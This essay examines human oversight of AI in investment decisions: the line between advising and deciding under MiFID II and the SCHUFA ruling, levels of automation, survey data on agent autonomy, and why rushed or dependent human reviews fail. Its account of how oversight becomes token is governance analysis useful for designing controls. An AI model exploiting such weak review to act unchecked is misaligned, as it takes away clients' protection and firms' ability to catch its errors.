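# Human oversight of AI in investment decisions: advice, delegation and automation complacency

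## Who makes an investment decision, and where AI enters

Human oversight of AI in investment decisions means that a person checks, approves or can stop what an AI system does with someone's money. The system may only forecast returns or suggest a portfolio, or it may place the trades itself. In either case, firms and regulators count on the person to catch its mistakes. This is hard because people tend to check a usually reliable machine less than they should, which researchers call automation complacency. What the person should check is also unclear at first, because an investment decision is rarely one act by one person.

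### One decision, followed through

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has £400,000 in her pension, with 80% in company shares and 20% in bonds (interest-paying loans to governments and companies). She hopes to retire in seven years and wonders whether to move £80,000 from shares to bonds, for a 60/40 split.

Someone first has to gather information. A financial adviser asks a client about her other savings, her debts, when she will need the money and how she would react to a large loss. Analysts at investment firms collect company accounts, prices and economic statistics.

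Analysts and portfolio managers (the people who run pooled money such as a pension fund) then forecast what shares and bonds will return. If they expect 6% a year from shares and 4% from bonds, her present mix should earn 5.6% a year and the new one 5.2%, so the move would cost her about £1,600 a year in expected return. In exchange, she would lose less in a crash. If shares fell by 30% and bonds held steady, her loss would be £72,000 instead of £96,000.

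The adviser weighs those numbers against her circumstances and recommends the move, and she authorises it. If she has given a manager discretionary authority, meaning permission to trade without asking her each time, the manager authorises it and she may learn of it afterwards. Compliance staff check that the advice and the paperwork meet the rules, and risk staff check that a portfolio stays within its limits, such as how much it may hold in one company. In a small advice firm, one person may do most of this.

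To execute a routine £80,000 switch, the pension provider's dealing desk sells units of one fund and buys units of another. Moving £800 million for a pension scheme is harder because selling that much at once would push the price down, so a trader breaks the order into pieces and sells them over hours or days.

Monitoring is ongoing because the portfolio can change without anyone making a decision. If shares rise by 20% while bonds stay flat, her 60/40 split drifts to about 64/36, and the adviser or manager has to notice and decide whether to correct it.

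Mistakes made early in this sequence are hard to see later. If the forecast for shares should have been 8%, the move costs her £3,200 a year in expected return, twice what she thought. But she reads a recommendation that seems sensible, the compliance officer finds a complete file, and the dealing desk receives an order of the right size, so all of them can do their own checks properly and still miss the error.

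### The kinds of AI involved

Statistical trading models are the oldest kind. They turn patterns in past prices and other data into signals to buy or sell. Some firms use the models only for forecasts, which a portfolio manager reads. Others connect them directly to the market, so a signal becomes an order. Traders also use algorithms for the narrower job of splitting a large order into small ones.

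A robo-adviser is an online service that uses automated rules or models to recommend or manage a portfolio. The woman in the example would fill in a questionnaire about her age, goals and tolerance for loss, and the service would match her answers to a ready-made portfolio. Many services also buy the funds and restore the split when it drifts. A robo-adviser can therefore cover nearly the whole sequence, though its rules may be simple.

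A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of writing. An assistant built on one can summarise a company's accounts, explain a bond fund or draft the adviser's letter, but a person has to act on that text before any money moves. Some firms go further and use the models to produce and test ideas. Matt, who writes the finance newsletter AI Street, describes an internal tool called AlphaGPT at the investment firm Man Group. It generates trading ideas, writes the code for them and backtests them, which means running them on past data to see how they would have done.

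An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools. It is typically a language model with access to things like data feeds, spreadsheets and, if the firm allows it, the system that places orders. According to a description in AI Street, the traditional systematic trader had fixed rules and checked whether the market matched them, while an agent keeps taking in new data, sorts the situation into one of many possible states and picks the action that looks best for that state. The newsletter ties this to the Markov decision process, a mathematical framework for choosing actions when each action affects which state comes next. That fits trading systems trained by trial and error better than it fits a language model with a few tools attached. A supervisor can read a fixed rule in advance, but with either kind of system it is much harder to list in advance what it might do.

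In Disrupts' *From trading terminal to AI agent*, the futures trader Amir Naser Hojati points out that an agent can analyse, recommend and execute in one step, and concludes that firms must settle beforehand who owns the trade. In the pension example, the recommendation and the order were separate, with a client, an adviser and a compliance officer in between. An agent with access to the order system can trade without any of them unless someone builds in a stop. Agents don't have to be given that access. Mannix (2026), in *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents*, describes a more modest use, in which agents analyse investments, risks and portfolio choices at scale for human managers.

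The agent may also belong to the client. 中财网's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限 戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports what American firms said about such agents in October 2026. Charles Schwab, a broker holding $13.3 trillion of client assets, blocks unauthorised agents from logging in with a client's credentials. It plans a controlled channel through which outside AI models could read balances and investment research but could not transfer money. Citigroup does not let third-party agents log in to customer accounts. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said customers who give such an agent access to their account must take responsibility for that choice. No US federal law fully settles how developer, firm and user share liability for an agent's losses.

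### In the loop and on the loop

People in the field distinguish two ways for a person to oversee such a system. One is to keep a human in the loop, which means that nothing takes effect until a person approves it. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, took this position in the same round of statements, saying that a human should take part in the authorisation before money leaves an account, 中财网 reports. In the pension case, an agent could complete all the paperwork for the £80,000 switch, but the switch would not happen until the client or her manager approved it.

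With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can step in. In the £800 million sale, for example, an algorithm sells shares in small lots all day, too many for anyone to approve one by one. A trader monitors the price and the amount left to sell and can slow or halt the program, but it keeps selling if the trader looks away.

So inattention has different consequences in the two cases. An absent approver stops the business, which the firm will notice quickly. An absent monitor stops nothing, and the firm may find out only when something has gone wrong. (An approver who clicks yes without reading is harder to spot than either.)

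### How far firms have gone

The best recent figures on agents come from the United Kingdom. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, reports the fourth survey on the subject by the central bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. Of the 196 firms that responded, among them banks, insurers and investment firms, only 105 completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about agents. The table uses the percentages in DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), a press account of the survey, and converts them into numbers of firms, assuming the percentages are of all 105 firms.

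| What firms reported about AI agents | Share | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Agents deployed | 80% | 84 |
| Agents that support human decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Agents that act within preset rules | 46% | 48 |
| Conditional autonomy: certain actions need human approval | 22% | 23 |
| Broad autonomy: agents start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |
| Sensitive tasks such as executing trades, now or planned within a year | at most 9% | at most 9 |

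That assumption needs some care because DIGIT gives the full-survey respondents as the base for the first figure but does not repeat the base for the four kinds of use. If those percentages refer only to the 84 firms that have agents, about 64% of all full-survey respondents use them for decision support, 37% let them act within preset rules and 18% give them conditional autonomy. On either reading, about two firms give agents broad autonomy. The four shares add up to 150%, so firms evidently reported more than one kind of use, and a firm in the 2% that allows broad autonomy may well use most of its agents only for decision support.

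The 46% also doesn't mean that nearly half of these firms let agents trade. Firms most often deployed agents for coding and office productivity, and an agent that files a document according to a rule would presumably count as acting within preset rules. The 9% is more relevant to investment. It covers a group of sensitive tasks that also includes initiating payments and approving customer outcomes, so the figure for trades alone is at most 9% and could be lower. But some respondents may do little trading, which would lower the percentage for reasons unrelated to caution. The share among asset managers could be quite different.

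The survey also relies on firms' descriptions of themselves, and only about a hundred firms answered the questions relevant here. Each firm counts once whatever its size, so the percentages don't measure how much money agents handle. The two regulators presented the results as evidence about the participating firms only, and warned against comparing years directly because the respondents and the scope changed. The share of responding firms using some form of AI was 58% in 2022, 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and 86% in 2026.

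Another survey found far more autonomy. According to CIO Dive, a technology news site, the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance found in June 2026 that 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. That is about 58% of all firms, compared with 2% with broad autonomy in the British survey. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in what counts as autonomy. An agent that acts within preset rules, or asks for approval only now and then, is autonomous in some sense, and a survey that counts such agents will produce a high figure. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise scepticism about banks' claims of AI adoption, partly because it is not clearly defined what firms are claiming to have. The British figures are more useful here because they separate the degrees of autonomy, although the sample is small.

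Firms can also have agents without overseeing them. Of the firms that completed the full British survey, 94% had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that just 24% of firms said they understood such third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances. A person supervising a bought-in system may therefore have little to go on besides its output.

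### What large firms say they will not allow

The same article relays a Financial Times report of 13 November 2026 that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the hedge funds Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades on its own. Traders seem to expect this to last. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that they think the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships will keep them in work for a while, though their own jobs are at stake.

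These firms still use AI heavily in the steps before the trade. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that executives at a New York conference in October 2026 described investment teams at Citadel that have built AI versions of themselves to do independent research. Citadel encourages its fundamental teams, which pick investments by studying the underlying businesses, to use AI to challenge ideas and prepare for meetings, but does not want AI to come up with the investment case. At the same event, Greg Bond, chief investment officer at Man Group, warned of "cognitive surrender", meaning employees relying too heavily on AI output.

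The meaning of "deciding" in these statements is less clear. Matt reports that Bridgewater's chief executive, Nir Bar Dea, has said the firm's $2 billion AI fund earns returns "uncorrelated to what our humans do". If so, the fund's positions presumably come largely from the models. A person may approve each trade, or may approve the models and their limits. Or the firm may mean only the newer language-model agents when it rules out AI decisions. Each possibility fits the claim that a human decides, but the amount left for the human to do varies widely among them.

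## The line between advising and deciding

An advisory AI tool informs or recommends, and leaves a person to choose and act. With a decision-making system, the output takes effect without a person approving each case. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. For example, if a trade goes ahead unless the client objects by the next day, it isn't obvious whether a client who doesn't object has chosen it.

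Lawyers and engineers draw the line between advising and deciding in at least three ways. Under investment law, the test is who has the authority to order a trade. Engineers who study automation look at which steps the machine performs and which a person performs. In a case about credit scores, the European Union's highest court looked at how far the score determines the outcome in practice, regardless of who formally makes the decision.

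### Who has the authority

The second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), the EU's main law on investment services, defines investment advice as "the provision of personal recommendations to a client" about one or more transactions. It defines portfolio management as managing portfolios under clients' mandates "on a discretionary client-by-client basis". Both definitions appear in *Article 4 Definitions*, on the website of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). In the pension example, an adviser who recommends the £80,000 switch and waits for an answer is giving advice, while a manager who makes the switch under discretionary authority and reports it afterwards is managing a portfolio.

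Advice in this sense is narrower than the everyday word. ESMA's *Supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II* (2023) sets out five conditions, all of which must hold:

- There is a recommendation.
- It concerns transactions in particular financial instruments.
- The firm presents it as suitable for the client or bases it on her circumstances.
- It isn't addressed only to the public.
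- It goes to her as an investor, or to someone acting for an investor.

Telling the client that bonds would suit her better than shares is therefore usually only generic advice. If the firm then names a bond fund, that becomes investment advice. Implicit suggestions count too, such as ESMA's example of highlighting one of several products with the phrase "people like you tend to buy this product". ESMA adds that a disclaimer doesn't change this. It also treats automated client-facing systems as advisers, so a client can receive investment advice in the legal sense without a human adviser.

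Advice differs from portfolio management in whether the client has to act before each trade. ESMA set out this distinction for copy trading, in which a client's account repeats another trader's trades, usually automatically. *Supervisory expectations in relation to firms offering copy trading services* (2023) classes the service as portfolio management if orders go through without further action from the client. A single click on an "autocopy" button can be the mandate. If the client has to act before every transaction, the firm is providing some other service, such as advice or order execution. The guidance isn't binding, and ESMA wants supervisors to judge each service on its facts, but it is still current, since ESMA's *Autotrading* (2025) applied the same reasoning to crypto-assets.

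The classification affects what the client is told about costs. A firm that advises on each copied trade must tell her the cost of that trade beforehand, whereas a portfolio manager gives her cost information before the service starts and doesn't have to disclose the cost of each later decision. British law kept the EU wording, although the FCA's definition of *investment advice* now excludes "targeted support", a newer service in which firms make suggestions designed for groups of similar customers.

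In the United States, the equivalent distinction is between non-discretionary and discretionary accounts. Under the *Glossary of Terms* for the form that investment advisers file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a firm has discretionary authority if it has "authority to decide which securities to purchase and sell for the client" or can choose the client's other advisers. According to ThinkAdvisor (2016), a trade publication, advisers may count a portfolio towards their official assets under management only if they supervise it continuously and regularly, which is harder to show without discretion.

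American law has two refinements that are useful for AI. CertFuel's *Discretionary Accounts*, a study guide for brokers' exams, summarises a broader federal definition of investment discretion. The definition covers people who in fact make the decisions, even if someone else shares responsibility, and lets the SEC add other kinds of influence. The guide also describes an exception for time and price. If a client tells a broker what to buy and how much, the broker can choose when to buy and at what price that day without written discretionary authority.

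Both legal systems classify a service by whether the client or the firm makes the decision, so the legal category doesn't show whether a person or a machine made the choice inside the firm, or how much human oversight there was. A manager with discretionary authority might read an AI forecast, disagree with half of it and place the trade herself. That is portfolio management, although the AI only advised her. A robo-adviser might send a client a recommendation that nobody at the firm has read, but the service is still advice if the client has to press a button before anything happens.

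### Which steps the machine performs

Engineers faced this problem in aircraft cockpits and air traffic control well before financial regulators did. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits any task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For the pension, those stages would be collecting prices and the client's details, forecasting returns, choosing the 60/40 split and placing the orders. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The algorithm that sells £800 million of shares in small lots automates nearly all of the last stage, but a person has already decided what to sell and how much.

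They used a ten-level scale for the choice itself. The table describes the levels in plain words and adds what each one leaves to the person.

| Level | What the system does | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Finds the options, chooses and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses from those few and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
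| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it in time | Objects before the deadline |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Reads the notice and tries to undo mistakes |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Has to think of asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if the system selects the case for reporting | Sees only what the system reports |
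| 10 | Acts without involving the person | Nothing |

Under the definitions used here, the line falls between levels 5 and 6, because level 6 is the lowest level at which a trade can happen without a person acting. Levels on the same side of the line still differ. Someone at level 2 has to compare every bond fund on offer, while someone at level 5 may only have to click.

*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review commissioned by the FCA's board, sets out a newer scale for consumer finance, with five roles for the human as AI takes on more. An operator uses AI on demand, so the pension client might ask it to explain a bond fund and then do everything else herself. A collaborator plans and acts with the AI, so she might compare several funds with it, changing the assumptions as she goes. A consultant gives guidance when the AI, which takes the lead, asks for it.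 The AI could draw up the whole plan for the switch and ask her how large a loss she could bear. An approver signs off steps that the AI has prepared, such as the transfer between funds. An observer sets limits in advance and then monitors the AI, which could keep restoring the 60/40 split on its own while she reads a log of its trades.

The consultant role is less clear than the others. In the review's summary, the AI compares options and makes a recommendation, and the human decides. In the fuller explanation, the AI leads while the human gives guidance, and in a later passage it carries out tasks and seeks guidance when necessary. A client who is asked only for her preferences has less control than one who chooses between finished plans, so a firm that called its customers "consultants" would leave unclear how much control they have.

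Approval has a similar problem. In Mills's account, the approver authorises "key steps", so other steps can go ahead without her. Suppose an AI agent picks the bond fund, fills in the forms and asks for approval only of the final transfer. The client can veto the transfer, but she may never have looked at a second fund. Whether she made the investment decision depends on which steps someone designated as key. Mills makes the more general point that an agent's regulatory significance depends on what it may do, how much it decides for itself and where in the process a human gives approval.

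Mills uses the spectrum mainly to show how the risks change from role to role. For operators, the risks concern accuracy and whether to rely on the answer. For collaborators and consultants, they are over-reliance and influence that resembles advice. For approvers, the risks depend on how well someone set the permissions. Observers raise harder questions about consent and about who compensates the client when something goes wrong. Mills doesn't expect every use to move through all five roles.

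A firm can apply both scales before launch by looking at what a system can do without a person. But the scales describe the job the designer left for the person, who may not be doing it. A system gets the same level whether its approver reads every page or clicks without reading.

### How far the output settles the outcome

The third approach comes from a credit case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) and usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. It gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld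 the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The dispute turned on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. If SCHUFA was right, the score was an input to someone else's decision and Article 22 didn't apply to it. The court disagreed, and its reasoning goes roughly like this:

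1. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, when that decision rests solely on automated processing, and when it has legal effects on a person or affects her in a similarly significant way.
2. The regulation has no definition of "decision", but its wording and preamble support a broad one. A calculated probability that someone will repay can count.
3. SCHUFA produced its score by automated profiling, meaning that it used personal data to evaluate someone automatically.
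4. When a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore affected her significantly, even though the refusal came from the bank.
5. So where the score plays a determining role in whether a bank grants credit, producing it is itself an automated decision.

The CJEU applied the words "solely on automated processing" to the making of the score rather than to the whole process from application to refusal. A bank employee who looks at the file after the score is made therefore doesn't take the score outside Article 22 if the bank nearly always follows it.

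The court's second argument was that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have no way to get an explanation of the score. People subject to automated decisions have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind them. But SCHUFA wouldn't have to provide it, because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't, because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

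The conclusion depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is a claim about how banks behave. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that the CJEU took this premise from the German court that referred the case, and that the score counted as a decision because of this factual finding. If banks lent to half the people with low scores, the conclusion wouldn't follow. The judges also set no threshold, so it isn't clear whether refusals in 80% of cases would be enough. The finding also covers only what happens after a bad score. A bank could refuse nearly everyone with a bad score and still examine applicants with good ones carefully.

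Legally, this reasoning applies only partly to investment, because Article 22 protects people from automated evaluations of themselves. A robo-adviser that uses a client's age, savings and answers about risk to label her "cautious" is evaluating her much as SCHUFA evaluated OQ. But the reasoning doesn't cover most of what a hedge fund does, such as using a model to forecast a 6% return on shares, because that evaluates shares rather than a person.

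The effect on the person also has to be significant. Suppose the "cautious" label puts the pension client in a portfolio with 40% in shares instead of 60%. On the returns assumed earlier, that lowers her expected return by £1,600 a year. Over many years that is a lot of money, but she can usually reject the portfolio or go elsewhere, and it is hard to say whether a court would compare it to being refused a loan. If it did, the firm still wouldn't necessarily have to stop. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person or that have her explicit consent, and a robo-adviser would probably rely on one of these. The client would then have the right to have a human at the firm intervene, to give her own view and to contest the decision. (Since the ruling came after Brexit, it doesn't bind British courts.)

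The argument about the missing explanation applies fairly well to investment advice. An advice firm that buys its risk-scoring software is in the same position as the bank, and most firms in the British survey did not claim to understand their bought-in systems in depth. The argument is weaker when one firm both builds the model and advises the client, because that firm has the information the client needs.

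Outside the GDPR, the court's approach can serve as a general test, under which an output counts as a decision if the people who receive it nearly always follow it. Applying this test requires looking at what people did with the outputs, whereas reading a contract or a system design is enough for the other two.

### Five hard examples

In the table, "advising" and "deciding" refer to the AI system, and the legal column uses the MiFID II categories.

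| Example | Legal authority | Function | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trade proceeds unless the client objects within 24 hours | Portfolio management | Level 6: deciding | Depends on how clients use the veto |
| A shortlist silently drops most securities | Investment advice at most | Level 3: advising | Decides what to exclude, advises on the rest |
| An adviser accepts every recommendation | Investment advice | Level 4: advising | Probably deciding |
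| An agent trades within preset limits | Portfolio management, if a firm runs it for a client | Level 7 or higher: deciding | Depends on how much the limits leave open |
| A summary leaves out a key risk | Usually just information | Advising, but with heavily automated information | Can settle the outcome |

The 24-hour trade is the easiest of the five in European law because ESMA considered almost exactly this case. If a client has a limited time to approve, change or cancel a trade, and it goes ahead when she doesn't respond, her involvement wasn't necessary, so the firm is managing her portfolio. The American definition probably gives the same result, since a firm that can trade when a client doesn't respond has authority to decide what to buy. The ten-level scale also gives this result. In Mills's spectrum, the case falls between approver and observer because the client can stop each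 trade but doesn't have to approve it.

The influence test may give a different result. If the service proposes 50 trades in a year and the client reads the reasons and cancels 15, she shapes the portfolio about as much as she would with an ordinary adviser. If she cancels none, she may have agreed with all of them or never opened the messages. The legal and functional tests avoid this ambiguity because they depend on what happens to a trade when she doesn't respond, such as when she is in hospital or on holiday. Reversing the default, so that a trade lapses unless she approves it, would move the service from level 6 to level 5 even if its recommendations stayed the same.

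Suppose an adviser's software shortlists 12 funds from 3,000. The adviser chooses among the 12 and the client approves the choice, so this is investment advice. It would still be advice if the adviser recommended three of them as equally suitable. If the client uses the tool herself, it may not be advice at all. ESMA considers a filter unlikely to be a recommendation if it only helps people find products with features they have chosen. A filter is closer to a recommendation if the firm's tool determines which features matter. On the functional test, narrowing the options to a few is level 3, which is well within advising.

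Yet for the other 2,988 funds, the software's output was final. No one rejected them, and no one could have restored a fund without knowing it was missing. This resembles the finding about low credit scores, which worked as a veto even though a bank made the loan decision, although the resemblance is only in the reasoning, since a fund has no rights under the GDPR. So one output can be a decision about 99.6% of the funds and advice about the rest. This depends largely on the software removing funds silently. If it showed what it had dropped and why, the adviser could disagree, and the output would be closer to a recommendation. European firms must tell clients what range of instruments they may recommend, but that general explanation wouldn't show which funds the software removed for this client on this occasion.

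Legally, an adviser who accepts every recommendation from the software looks like an ordinary adviser, because she makes the recommendation to her client and the client authorises the trade. Functionally, the software is at level 4, or at level 5 if it also prepares the order for her to release. The influence test suggests instead that the software is deciding, but her acceptance rate alone can't establish this. If she has accepted 200 recommendations in a row, she may have checked them all and found them sound, or she may have read none of them, and her record would be the same. The difference shows only when the software is wrong. If 10 of the next 200 recommendations are bad and she accepts all 10, the software has been making the decisions for some time.

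The CJEU didn't make this distinction. The court found it sufficient that low scores nearly always led to refusals, and didn't ask whether the banks would have refused the same people anyway. That makes sense for a law meant to give people an explanation, since OQ needed one in either case. But this test is too crude to measure oversight, because it would count a diligent reviewer who nearly always agreed with an excellent system as no reviewer at all. The broader American definition, which covers whoever in fact makes the decisions, comes closer to addressing the problem. However, it was written for people, and it is doubtful that it could apply to software rather than to the company that supplies it.

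A client whose agent trades within preset limits chooses the limits but not the individual trades. She might let it hold between 50% and 70% of her portfolio in shares and tell it to sell any fund that falls by 15%. ESMA doesn't count setting stop-loss limits or approving trades in bulk beforehand as intervening in each transaction, and it compares bulk approval to a blank cheque. A firm that runs such an agent for her is therefore managing her portfolio. If she runs it on her own account, there may be no firm acting as manager, and the distinction between advice and portfolio management gives no clear answer, which complicates the supervision of retail trading agents. Under the functional test, the agent is deciding and the client is an observer in Mills's sense, whoever runs the agent.

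But limits can be tight or loose. In the earlier case, a 20% rise in shares pushed the client's 60/40 split to about 64/36. Suppose she holds one share fund and one bond fund, now worth £448,000 together. If she told the agent to restore the 60/40 split using those two funds, it can only sell £19,200 of the share fund and buy the bond fund with the proceeds. The agent acts without approval, but the client has effectively decided. If she told it to keep shares between 50% and 70% using any funds, it can hold anything from £224,000 to £313,600 in shares and choose among thousands of funds. Both agents fall on the same side of the line under the functional test, but on different sides under the influence test.

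Some legal rules take account of how much choice is left to the broker or program. The American time and price exception treats a broker who chooses only when to trade and at what price as having very little discretion. MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically sets details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". A program that picks only the timing would meet this definition even if a person chose the investment, although American law treats that much discretion as minor. The American rule is meant to protect clients from unauthorised decisions, while the European one is meant to identify automated trading in markets.

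In the last example, an AI assistant condenses a 120-page fund document into one page and leaves out that the fund can suspend withdrawals for six months. The adviser reads the page, likes the fund and recommends it to the woman who hopes to retire in seven years. The summary contains no recommendation, so it has no legal category while it stays inside the firm. If the firm sent it to a client, it would normally count as information, but it could become an implicit recommendation if it emphasised the fund's advantages over others. Firms must also make sure that what they send clients is "fair, clear and not misleading". Mills uses summarising product terms as his example of the operator role, the lowest on his spectrum, although he lists accuracy among its risks.

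The four stages are more informative here than a single scale of autonomy, because the system did none of the choosing but nearly all of the acquiring and analysing of information. If the adviser would have rejected the fund because of the suspension clause, the omission changed the outcome just as a bad recommendation would have. It is also harder to notice than a bad recommendation, because nothing on the page prompts the adviser to question it. Adding a second person to approve the purchase wouldn't help if she was given the same page, unless she or the adviser opened the fund document.

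## What makes a human review meaningful

A firm that counts on a human check to protect its clients is relying on an argument, which goes roughly like this: if the AI recommends something bad for a client, the reviewer will notice and refuse, so the client won't come to harm. That needs at least six premises:

1. The reviewer has the authority to refuse.
2. She is competent to judge the recommendation.
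3. She has the relevant information.
4. She has enough time.
5. Her judgement is independent of the AI's.
6. She pays no penalty for disagreeing.

A human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. Whether she does so also depends on her independence and on whether she would be penalized for it.

A firm can't make up for a missing condition by doing more to meet another. If each of the six conditions held in 90% of cases, independently of the rest, all six would hold in only about 53%. In practice the conditions probably tend to fail together, since a rushed adviser is often short of information too. That would raise the figure, but to no more than 90%.

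### What goes wrong without each condition

Authority means that a reviewer's refusal takes effect. Suppose an adviser's software recommends a bond fund for a client with a £400,000 pension, and the adviser thinks it is the wrong fund. If the screen offers only "approve" and "approve with comment", or if a refused case goes back to the software and returns unchanged, the client gets the fund despite the adviser's objection. Authority can also be too narrow. An adviser who can reject individual recommendations but can't get anyone to fix the tool may correct the same mistake 20 times while her colleagues let it through.

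A competent reviewer understands the tool as well as the investments. An adviser may know a lot about pensions without knowing that her software treats a blank answer about debts as "no debts". She then reads "no debts" as a fact about the client and lets through an error in plain view. But competence cannot catch every error. In the pension example, the forecast for shares was 6% a year when it should have been 8%, and an adviser could not tell from experience which was right. At best she could notice a forecast far outside the range that other forecasters use.

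Without the relevant information, a reviewer can check only whether a recommendation is internally consistent. If the software labels a client "cautious" and gives cautious clients 40% in shares, the recommendation will look consistent even if the client said on the phone last week that she now plans to work until 70. The adviser needs information that didn't come through the AI, such as the adviser's own notes or the original fund document. If the firm bought the system from a vendor, the adviser may also lack the reasons behind its output.

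Even a capable adviser with a complete file doesn't read it when time is short. Time is the easiest condition to quantify, and the example in the next part does so.

Independence matters because a check adds protection only where the reviewer's mistakes differ from the machine's. Suppose the software makes a serious mistake in 5% of its recommendations, and an adviser working from her own notes catches 80% of them. Then 1% of all recommendations are both wrong and approved. If she starts from the software's summary and reasons instead, she might catch only 20% of the mistakes, and 4% would get through. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how much can depend on independence. She can use the AI and still be independent, as long as she has some way of reaching a different answer. A second AI tool from the same supplier may not give her one, because it could share the first tool's data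 and faults.

Informal penalties can discourage an adviser from disagreeing with the software. Approving a recommendation might take one click, while refusing it requires a form, a written reason and a conversation with a manager. She can also be blamed for a client's loss if she overrode the software, whereas if she approved a bad recommendation she can say that she followed the firm's system. She might therefore notice an error and still approve the recommendation, even though she has full authority to refuse it. Rewarding refusals wouldn't solve this, because advisers would then refuse good recommendations too.

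Meeting all six conditions gives a reviewer the opportunity to catch an error, but it doesn't make her attentive. She could also override a good recommendation and leave the client worse off.

### 120 recommendations in four hours

An adviser who has 120 recommendations to approve in a four-hour shift has two minutes for each one if she never takes a break. Adults read very roughly 240 words a minute, so she could read about 480 words per case, or one page, with no time left to do anything else.

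The table lists some checks she might want to make. The times are rough assumptions, except the second-to-last, which is calculated from the reading speed for 120 pages at 400 words a page.

| Check | Time | Possible in two minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| The client, account and amount match | 15 seconds | Yes |
| The share of risky assets is within the range for the client's risk label | 15 seconds | Yes |
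| The fund is on the firm's approved list | 10 seconds | Yes |
| The cost is within the usual limit | 20 seconds | Yes |
| The stated reason fits the client's stated goal | 30 seconds | Yes |
| The adviser's meeting notes agree with the questionnaire | 5 minutes | No |
| Two similar funds would not have been better | 10 minutes | No |
| The client's circumstances haven't changed (by phone) | 15 minutes | No |
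| The full fund document contains no unwelcome terms | 200 minutes | No |
| The return forecasts are reasonable | Hours, and probably a specialist | No |

The five checks that fit in a two-minute review take 90 seconds together, which leaves the adviser half a minute to think. Most of them compare one field with another, which software can do faster and without fatigue, so these are the checks where she adds the least. The mistakes that a person is needed to catch, such as outdated information about the client's life, take longer than two minutes to find.

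Giving every case ten minutes would take 20 hours, or five shifts. If an adviser costs the firm £50 an hour, each review would cost about £8.33 instead of £1.67. The extra £6.67 is trivial for the pension client, whose switch changes her expected return by £1,600 a year, but it is more than 1% of what someone saving £50 a month pays in over a year. A firm with many small accounts therefore has a real reason to keep reviews short, although doing so gives it less reason to present them as protection.

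The adviser could also divide her time unevenly. If she spent 30 seconds on each of 110 cases, she would have about 18 minutes for each of the other ten. This would be a much better use of the shift, provided she picked the right ten. But if the software picks the ten cases where its confidence is lowest, she will spend only 30 seconds on any case where its confidence is high and it is wrong.

### What privacy law asks of the reviewer

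The rules that come closest to the six conditions are in data protection law, not investment law. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing, so an obvious way around it is to add a person. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they finalised in 2018. Under these guidelines, oversight must be meaningful and not a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

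The guidelines therefore list authority, competence and information as criteria. They set no minimum time, but an adviser can hardly consider all the relevant data in two minutes, so the reviews in the 120-case shift would probably fail the test. But as with the SCHUFA score, this matters only where the software evaluates the client herself.

Britain has since rewritten its own version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act doesn't specify what the person must know or how long she must have, but ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. GLACIS, a vendor that publishes a compliance guide for financial firms, gives 5 February 2026 as the date the new basis for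 automated decisions took effect.

The Act also lets firms automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. In return, they must tell the person about the decision and let her make her case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so a firm has an incentive to keep its adviser's two-minute review, call it meaningful and avoid them. That might protect the client less well than an openly automated service, because she would have neither a proper review nor this particular right to contest the outcome. She could still complain to the firm and to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

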